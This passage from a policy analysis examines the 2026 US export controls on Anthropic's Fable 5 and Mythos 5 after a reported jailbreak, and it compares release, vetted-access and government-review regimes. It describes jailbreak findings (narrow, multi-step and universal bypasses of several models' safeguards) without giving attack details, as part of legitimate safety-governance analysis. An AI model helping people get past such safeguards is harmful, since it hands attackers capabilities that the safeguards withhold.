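The officials' best argument concerns Anthropic's conduct, since an easy remedy makes little difference if the company won't apply it. In a Politico account that IAPP relays, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident", and that the order would never have come if the company had moved "to fix or pause access". The administration called this "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump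 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Critics answer that Anthropic had almost no time. The open letter called for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). Software companies usually get months to remediate, but Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes to take both models down rather than repair one.

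A compromise was probably available that afternoon. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could presumably have sent all requests to review or repair code there too while it trained a better classifier. Programmers would have hated this, but everyone else would have kept Fable 5. The classifier Anthropic eventually added took up to two and a half weeks, which is too slow if every day is dangerous, but the cruder block could have protected the model in the meantime. Neither side's public account mentions such an offer.

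None of this explains withdrawing Mythos 5, whose users needed no jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach in April to reach the model that was restricted at the time. The government could cite that incident as evidence that vetting doesn't keep everyone else out, but it is a reason to improve account security and is unrelated to Amazon's finding.

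### Acting before the evidence is in

The government's case is stronger than the argument so far suggests if officials can't wait to find out which premises are true. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. They had no way of knowing how far an adversary had already got.

A narrow jailbreak can also be the first sign of a wider one. The UK institute's testers needed only about two more days to go from single answers to some multi-step attacks on Fable 5, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A hospital or a water company may not recover from a successful attack as easily as customers can recover from a few weeks without a product.

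A narrow jailbreak should worry officials less if testers often find such jailbreaks in well-protected models too. Suppose officials put the chance of a serious bypass at 10% before Amazon called. Suppose also that testers would find some narrow jailbreak within days 95% of the time if a serious bypass existed, and 80% of the time if it didn't. Finding one then raises the chance of a serious bypass only to about 12%. If Amazon had instead found a flaw that rival models missed, and that finding was ten times as likely with a serious bypass as without one, the chance would rise to about 53%.

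Even 12% could be enough to justify withdrawal if the possible harm is large. The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that a serious bypass does 1,000 units of harm a day and that withdrawal does 20 units of harm a day to users and defenders.

| Situation | Extra harm that withdrawal prevents each day if the bypass is serious | Extra cost each day | Chance of a serious bypass needed to justify withdrawal |
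|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have no alternative, and no milder remedy exists | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Attackers can do 90% of the harm with other models | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| The same, but a milder remedy costing 5 units would prevent 80% of the remaining harm | 20 | 15 | 75% |

In the first situation, 12% easily justifies withdrawal, but the 10% from before the finding does too, so the same reasoning would have ruled out the launch. Officials who accept it need a rule about which models may be sold, and the jailbreak is barely relevant. In the other two situations, 12% does not justify withdrawal. Uncertainty lowers the amount of proof officials need, but they still have to consider what else attackers could use and what else the developer could do.

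The argument from uncertainty also weakens with time. It can support a pause of a few days while someone runs a test like thezvi's, but Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks, and by then officials should have been relying on test results.

### Three standards for keeping a model on sale

Some of the confusion in June arose because officials and developers applied different standards. Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* describes a White House demand for zero jailbreaks, which security researchers call technically impossible. The article presents managed access and logging as the realistic alternatives.

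Officials may have been asking for less than complete protection against jailbreaks. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, which required fixing one technique. The government then accepted a classifier that still occasionally misses that technique. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He didn't say what standard the model had met.

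At least three standards are possible, and they give very different results for models on sale in the summer of 2026.

| Standard | Fable 5 in June | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreaks | Fails | Probably all fail |
| No universal jailbreaks | Passes, as far as anyone has shown | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail on FAR.AI's definition |
| No jailbreak with substantial capability gain | Probably passes on the public evidence | Mostly unknown, because few tests measure the gain |

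Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. That seems right, since the UK institute had broken every system it had tested. If models were required to have no jailbreaks, only those without the dangerous ability could stay on sale.

The standard also wrongly rewards developers for blocking less, which can reduce the number of jailbreaks. Fable 5 looked worse in June because of its wide safety margin. A more permissive model would have answered the same request without a bypass, so there would have been no jailbreak to report.

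A standard of no universal jailbreaks would have left Fable 5 on sale and taken some of its competitors off the market. GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks but would fail this standard if the universal jailbreak later reported for it is confirmed. A model passes as long as nobody finds one, so a developer that keeps testers away has an advantage. Officials would also be unable to tell whether a model had passed when faced with a claim like Pliny's, whose technique nobody else has seen. To be fair to developers that test hard, the standard would have to specify how much searching is enough.

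The breadth of a jailbreak can be a poor measure of its danger. A narrow jailbreak of a strong model might reveal an unknown flaw in software that many banks use, and so be more dangerous than a universal jailbreak of a weak model that unlocks only what a search engine already offers.

The standard of **no jailbreak with substantial capability gain** comes closest to measuring the harm that withdrawal could prevent. Grok 4.5 might meet it despite having hundreds of universal jailbreaks if its answers add little to what existing tools provide, but FAR.AI didn't check whether that is the case. The most capable model on the market would face the greatest risk of withdrawal, and a jailbreak that justified withdrawal in June might not justify it in December if rivals had caught up. This makes it harder for companies to plan, but withdrawing a model does prevent less harm once its rivals offer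 the same capabilities.

Applying the standard requires a definition of "substantial" and time to run the comparison, and officials had neither in June. Anthropic's draft scale grades the severity of jailbreaks but doesn't name a grade at which Anthropic would take a model offline. For the worst class, Anthropic promises only to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The standard is therefore better for deciding whether to restore a suspended model than for deciding whether to suspend one overnight.

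### Open-weight models

Recalling a model can't enforce any of these standards once its developer has published the weights. The technology site Techzine notes that people already run open models on their own hardware with the refusals removed and no other safeguards. A government could stop hosting companies from offering a model, which would inconvenience attackers who lack the hardware to run it themselves, but Techzine expects new offerings to keep replacing the ones that are shut down.

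Developers of open-weight models have to make this decision before release, because they can't recall published weights. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse for misinformation, then published it that November after a staged release. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and the caution was arguably unnecessary, but OpenAI could have changed its mind only before it published the full model.

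Withdrawing a hosted model also achieves less when open-weight models can do the same work. Kimi K2.7, which Techzine describes as open source, found the flaws in Amazon's report when Anthropic tried it, so recalling Fable 5 accomplished nothing for that task. For harder tasks, a recall delays access to the capability until an open model catches up. Stamos told Axios that Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws, and Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Both were arguing against the order, and Mythos 5.2's reported lead over rival models in November suggests that matching the most capable models was taking longer.

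A lead of a few months can be useful if defenders use it to repair software. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* described a limited "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks become much more common. On that view, the best use of the lead is to keep the restricted version running and withdraw, at most, the public one. The June order shut down both, so approved defenders also lost two weeks of the window.

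### The loss to defenders

By contrast, a month before the order, members of Congress had asked the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to expand controlled access to these tools for trusted defenders. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), they warned that AI could find and exploit flaws at a scale existing processes couldn't handle.

The critics say that Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, and also that withdrawing it took the best tools away from defenders. These claims seem at first to conflict, because if GPT-5.5 is good enough for attackers, it should be good enough for defenders too.

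Both claims can be true if they concern different abilities. Based on the public evidence, the jailbreak unlocked ordinary code review, which many models can do. The order removed access to much more, including all of Mythos 5 and everything Fable 5 did without a jailbreak. Project Glasswing partners lost the most, although the jailbreak concerned them least.

Milder remedies also hinder defenders. Moussouris complains in Luta Security's post that the new classifier interrupts everyday defensive work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. A programmer at a small hospital has only the public version, so a false positive there is a real loss. The harm is still much smaller than that of a shutdown, and Anthropic has since reduced it.

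Moussouris also cites the 2013 addition of "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. The wording was so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. The case shows that a rule written for attackers can easily restrict defenders too. It is weaker evidence about a temporary order against two named models, which officials reversed within weeks.

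### Whether withdrawal discourages reporting

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, so withdrawing a model could leave the public less safe if it makes people stop reporting them. In June, two models became unavailable about a day after Amazon spoke to the government. Anyone who finds another jailbreak may wonder whether a routine report will lead to the loss of a tool their colleagues depend on.

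Independent experts also risk political attack if they review a jailbreak report. After Anthropic asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report, an official called her a "radical Democrat", and an unnamed source suggested that hiring her had inflamed the dispute, according to Kahn. She has advised the government on cybersecurity and helped create the Pentagon's bug bounty. If this can happen to a reviewer with that record, others may decline the work, and officials would then have to decide whether to believe the developer or whoever found the jailbreak.

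Developers' incentives may change more than researchers'. A company that expects a narrow finding to end in withdrawal has reason to test less, write less down and keep its partners quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits already makes some developers ignore reports, and fear of an export order would encourage the same behaviour. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports a related worry among security experts that developers will remove abilities that defenders rely on. Stamos called the order a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

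The evidence since June is mixed, and it suggests that the threat of withdrawal can open reporting channels as well as close them. After the withdrawal, Anthropic launched an open HackerOne channel, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit to outside pressure. Anthropic also promised, in its agreement with the government, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. The threat may even encourage some finders to report, since they now know that officials respond faster than developers. Going to officials is useful if a developer has ignored a report of a dangerous jailbreak, but rivals could also do it to damage a competitor.

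The order probably does less to discourage reporting if developers and the people who find jailbreaks can predict what a report will lead to. A rule could give the developer a set time to repair a privately reported jailbreak, unless attackers were already using it or it gave them a large new capability. Most reports would then end in a patch. The June order was not predictable in this way, because Anthropic learned what the government considered intolerable only after it had launched the model.

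## How release and access are decided when safeguards may fail

A developer that expects someone to get past its safeguards can still release the model, because it can choose who gets it, which subjects it covers and how quickly access grows. The most drastic option is to take the model off sale. Each milder option addresses a particular kind of failure, and a developer can use most of them before launch or after a jailbreak is discovered.

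### Between full release and none

| Option | Safeguard failure it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: a small group first, then everyone | A weakness that testers missed | Most users wait |
| Vetted access: stronger abilities only for checked users | Classifiers that can't tell a defender from an attacker | Smaller organisations may not qualify, and a stolen account has few safeguards around it |
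| Blocking one domain, such as exploit writing | Wrong guesses about what a user intends | Professionals in that field lose the model's help |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Blocks on harmless requests | Worse answers, and the weaker model may still help an attacker |
| Usage limits | Automated searches for jailbreaks, and attacks that take many steps | Heavy legitimate users run out |
| Delay | Weaknesses that more testing would find | Everyone goes without the model |

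A staged release keeps most attackers from reaching a weakness the developer missed, but it may not reveal the weakness. Suppose one user in 10,000 has both the skill and the wish to find a serious jailbreak. A first group of 100 ordinary users then has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. The chance is lower still if the developer fills the first group with companies it trusts. A first stage in which no one finds a serious jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will hold after public release. The first stage provides better evidence about false positives, because trusted defenders encounter them in their ordinary work.

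A jailbreak that disguises the subject of a request can get past a block on a whole domain. Reserving the blocked capabilities for vetted users doesn't prevent this if the public version runs on the same weights, because an attacker can jailbreak the public version. To prevent it, a developer has to restrict the entire model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

Fallback doesn't stop an attack at all and only makes strict classifiers easier on users.

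A limit of 100 requests a day barely slows someone who wants one answer, but a search for a jailbreak that needs 5,000 attempts would take 50 days, giving the developer time to notice. Anthropic's early July cap on Fable 5 probably had another purpose, such as rationing computing power. Anthropic planned to let customers pay for use beyond their subscriptions, and an attacker could pay too.

Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time to test the safeguards or repair software that the model could attack. The delay also becomes harder to justify as rivals develop similarly capable models.

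### How developers judge that safeguards are enough

Developers set their own rules for choosing among these options. The Frontier Model Forum says its member firms judge whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, which safeguards are sufficient. In an earlier report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) called the field "nascent" and documented known limits of the methods its members used.

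The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model at the "High" level. A model at the "Critical" level needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI can argue that users won't be able to get the harmful help, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

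Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company can make the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the argument adequate.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy for the same purpose, but its reasons for releasing Fable 5 are easier to examine because it published them during the June dispute. Anthropic argued that the safeguards made misuse much less likely, that they were substantially more effective than those on any previously deployed model, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

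The comparison with earlier models is a weak reason for releasing a stronger one, because safeguards have to improve at least as fast as the ability they contain. If new safeguards halve the number of attacks that get through, but the model is ten times as likely to produce a working exploit, attackers end up with five times as many exploits. Anthropic's other two reasons don't show whether the safeguards improved enough, since it gives no figure for "greatly" and testers had limited time.

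The right question is how much risk remains, and OpenAI's and Google's rules come closer to addressing it. But neither 2025 framework sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or a minimum time that experts should need to find one, so two companies could apply the same words to the same test results and reach different decisions. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

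Developers' promises about what they will do if safeguards fail after release are vaguer. Google's framework provides for reviewing the safety case after release and updating the safeguards if necessary. Anthropic has promised to start work on mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the worst class, and was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. None of these promises specifies which jailbreaks would lead the company to take a model offline. A developer could set a trigger by tying a particular grade on a severity scale to a particular step, such as blocking a domain within a day.

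### GPT-5.6, Astra and the autumn releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages soon after the order against Fable 5. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that at the end of June OpenAI limited the first release to a small number of trusted partners at the US government's request, and that officials had to approve access case by case. Techzine described the company as "seemingly spooked by the Fable saga". Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse a request from a government that had just shut down a rival's model.

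OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after working closely with officials, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Neither account mentions a test result that prompted the move from partner access to public release. The pause kept GPT-5.6 away from most attackers while officials examined it, but the handpicked partners who had access were unlikely to attack its safeguards.

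In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. If they are right, the staged release and the government's involvement did not prevent one. The jailbreak was broader than anything Amazon is publicly known to have found in Fable 5, yet no comparable export order against OpenAI is known to have followed. Officials may have judged that GPT-5.6 without its safeguards was less dangerous than Fable 5 without its own, which would fit their earlier remark that only models at Mythos's level were a national security threat. But outsiders could not have predicted this difference in treatment from a published rule.

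OpenAI divided GPT-6 Astra's users into three lasting groups with different access: users of the ordinary release, approved defenders in the Daybreak tier, and a small group with the most advanced cyber functions. This reduces the need for a classifier to identify which exploit requests come from penetration testers. Separate access doesn't protect the ordinary release from someone who defeats its safeguards, so OpenAI still had to judge those safeguards sufficient for a model it had rated Critical.

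The government had a chance to check that judgment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for federal review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. Altman's remark therefore shows that OpenAI took part, but not whether officials tested the public version's safeguards or what they found.

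Anthropic kept its two-version design for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It reduced the number of blocks on the public version but continued to block exploit writing and penetration testing. This widens access more gradually than a choice between release and withdrawal would. If a new jailbreak appeared, Anthropic could also reverse one step, for example by blocking code scanning again, and leave the rest of the model in use.

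### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing from organisations that defend important software. The US government has also influenced the choice. Anthropic removed SK Telecom at the White House's request, and in June the Commerce Department approved a list of American organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5. By the end of that month, Anthropic was coordinating with officials on access for the remaining partners in the US and abroad.

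OpenAI made its vetted cyber access more widely available. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, introduced in February 2026, let individuals verify their identity online and companies request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply separately. Daybreak now offers approved defenders several levels of access, so passing one check doesn't automatically give a person access to everything.

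An identity check may not collect the information needed to apply a later restriction. The June order depended on nationality. Anthropic knew which organisations its Glasswing partners were, but its vetting evidently hadn't established each user's nationality. A future order might depend on a user's employer or location instead. Collecting all of this in advance would make a partial shutdown easier, but defenders would have to hand over more personal information.

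The check also can't show what a person will do next. An employee may misuse an approved account, or a thief may steal the password. Neither needs a jailbreak, because the developer has already lifted the relevant safeguards. Protection then depends on monitoring and on how quickly the developer closes the account.

The more accounts an access programme has, the more likely it is that at least one will be stolen. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each vetted account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. If 150 organisations have 20 accounts each, the chance that at least one of the 3,000 accounts is stolen is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With five accounts each, it falls to about 53%. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach Anthropic's restricted model. It therefore makes sense to limit what each account can do as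 well as who can have one.

When vetted users misuse a model, the developer can end their access, as it can with any customer. Anthropic committed in June to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse, but its commitments set no penalty for a partner whose account was involved. Criminal law still applies, and in a June 2026 order the president told the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers.

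### What governments can require

The United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements for reviewing new models, although it has used a binding export control to stop one. The European Union has a standing legal power to restrict a model. The main instruments are:

| Instrument | Is it binding? | What triggers it | Test for jailbreaks | Route back to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Not on developers | A classified threshold of cyber ability | None | None |
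| US review framework, August 2026 | No | Reportedly, leading closed models that pose a national security risk | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic's commitments, 30 June 2026 | Not in themselves | Major advances relevant to national security; significant jailbreaks | Officials can test the safeguards, with no stated pass mark | None |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No | Training and deploying frontier models | An auditor checks the company's controls, with no common method | None |
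| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Yes | The Commerce Department's judgment | None published | The department grants permission or lifts the controls |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the EU market | A breach of the provider's duties or a serious systemic risk | Providers must do adversarial testing, with no fixed pass mark | The provider can offer commitments to resolve a case |

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

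President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) a week before Fable 5 came out. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models.

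Under the order, this access can last up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press accounts usually count the 30 days back from public release instead, which can make the review appear to start much later. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August under the order. Under the press description, it could not begin until 1 September, the day partners were due to receive the model.

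Thirty days is a long time for testing compared with the few hours and two days the UK AI Security Institute needed to make progress against Fable 5, but the order's benchmark measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test of ability alone would treat them alike. Officials would also have to attack each version's safeguards to learn which one the public could safely use, which the order doesn't require.

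The government and the developer can also jointly choose which partners get early access. The order separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Katie Moussouris feared that such organisations, among others, would never qualify for Mythos. The order doesn't specify how a small hospital would pass a check designed for the most dangerous models, or who would run the model for it.

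The part of the order on model review does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. That limit applies only to that part, and ten days later the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the government had never used those powers to restrict an AI model before.

This history makes it harder for a company to treat the review as optional. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates substantial machinery, including the NSA's benchmarks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the result as a "soft compliance" system in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

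### The review framework

In July the details of the voluntary review were still under negotiation. White House officials confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials presented it on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The government thus adopted a voluntary, confidential review standard, and it had still not published the text when CBS News reported on it in September.

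Reports of the framework's contents are incomplete. It reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A group of officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, would conduct the reviews.

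Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints. This should make the review more useful for judging jailbreaks, because testing an early checkpoint may show what the model can do, but the developer often hasn't finished the classifiers around it. However, a late review leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems before the planned launch.

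During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use. These measures address theft and misuse inside the company. The limits on use could also slow work on safeguards if they applied to the company's red-teamers, who would lose up to a month of searching for bypasses.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, although their developers can't take back published weights. The exemption may help companies that are trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry US officials most, though a voluntary American review would have had little effect on them anyway.

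Keeping the thresholds secret makes it harder for attackers and foreign rivals to learn what the government tests. But companies that officials haven't briefed may stay out of the system because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish who must submit a model, what kinds of failure matter and how a developer can respond.

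Critics of the framework disagree about what should replace it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Representative Lori Trahan both object to the secrecy around it. Thierer called it a "de facto licensing regime," objected to the burden, and fears that there is already too much formal oversight. Trahan wants more, and is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework.

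The companies also disagree. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models. OpenAI wants one federal standard instead of differing state laws, and Google proposes an industry-supported body under federal supervision that would verify voluntary safety audits. A power to block releases would make the government's role clearer than an improvised export order, but the government would still need a rule for deciding which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify blocking a model.

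### Anthropic's commitments and the September accord

On the day the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to provide the safeguards with the models and assign technical staff to work with the testers. This fills the gap in the executive order by letting officials test both what a model can do and whether its safeguards work.

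Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials would then be less likely to hear about a jailbreak first from another company's chief executive, as happened in June. Anthropic would also give officials its threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order created.

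The commitments are Anthropic's own, and it decides what counts as "significant". They still have some force because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke them. But they don't specify what result would allow a release or how a suspended model could return. Anthropic wants these arrangements to lead to regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, but for now its competitors may not have accepted the same terms.

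The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers more developers. It calls for controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The companies cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and agree to stop their models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

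An outside auditor could discover that a developer has overstated how well its safeguards work, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord has no common auditor or testing method. One auditor might ask experts to spend weeks attacking a model, while another might only check that the company ran its planned tests. Both could report that the controls work as intended, but the first report would be far better evidence that the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

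On 3 December the companies and the administration set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. The accord therefore provided little outside checking of the autumn 2026 releases.

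The government's own testers have become less visible. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

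Closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money and influence, as some people hope, but they also make it more important to publish results. Otherwise the public couldn't tell whether officials restricted a model for technical or political reasons. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report could propose a clearer standard, but it would not itself be a process for reviewing models or restoring access to them.

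### The European Commission's power

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

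Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can examine a model through an API or other technical means before it acts. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 lists restriction and withdrawal separately, under the general condition that the step is "necessary and appropriate". The Act doesn't mention jailbreaks by name, but a narrow jailbreak that let users do only what other tools already allow would be a poor basis for such a request.

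Providers of models with systemic risk have to test them adversarially and reduce those risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance what level of risk they accept, and to release a model only if it stays within that level. If the risk later becomes unacceptable, they have to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and reassessing it. The code lists staged and vetted access as possible safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

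The code is closer to a usable rule than anything in the American arrangements because it links a failed safeguard to a new assessment and a new decision. But each company writes its own risk criteria, so the code sets no common limit on how many successful jailbreaks are acceptable.

The Act also lets the Commission settle a case through a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, Anthropic could have offered its new classifier in such a dialogue while Fable 5 stayed on sale. The procedure is less clear once the Commission has had a model withdrawn, because the Act sets no particular test or deadline for its return.

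An EU restriction would apply to the European market, not to people of a particular nationality wherever they are. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running in the United States and blocked it in Europe, which is much easier than checking each user's nationality. Attackers could try to get around the block by disguising their location, so a regional withdrawal would inconvenience European customers more than it would protect Europeans from a dangerous jailbreak.
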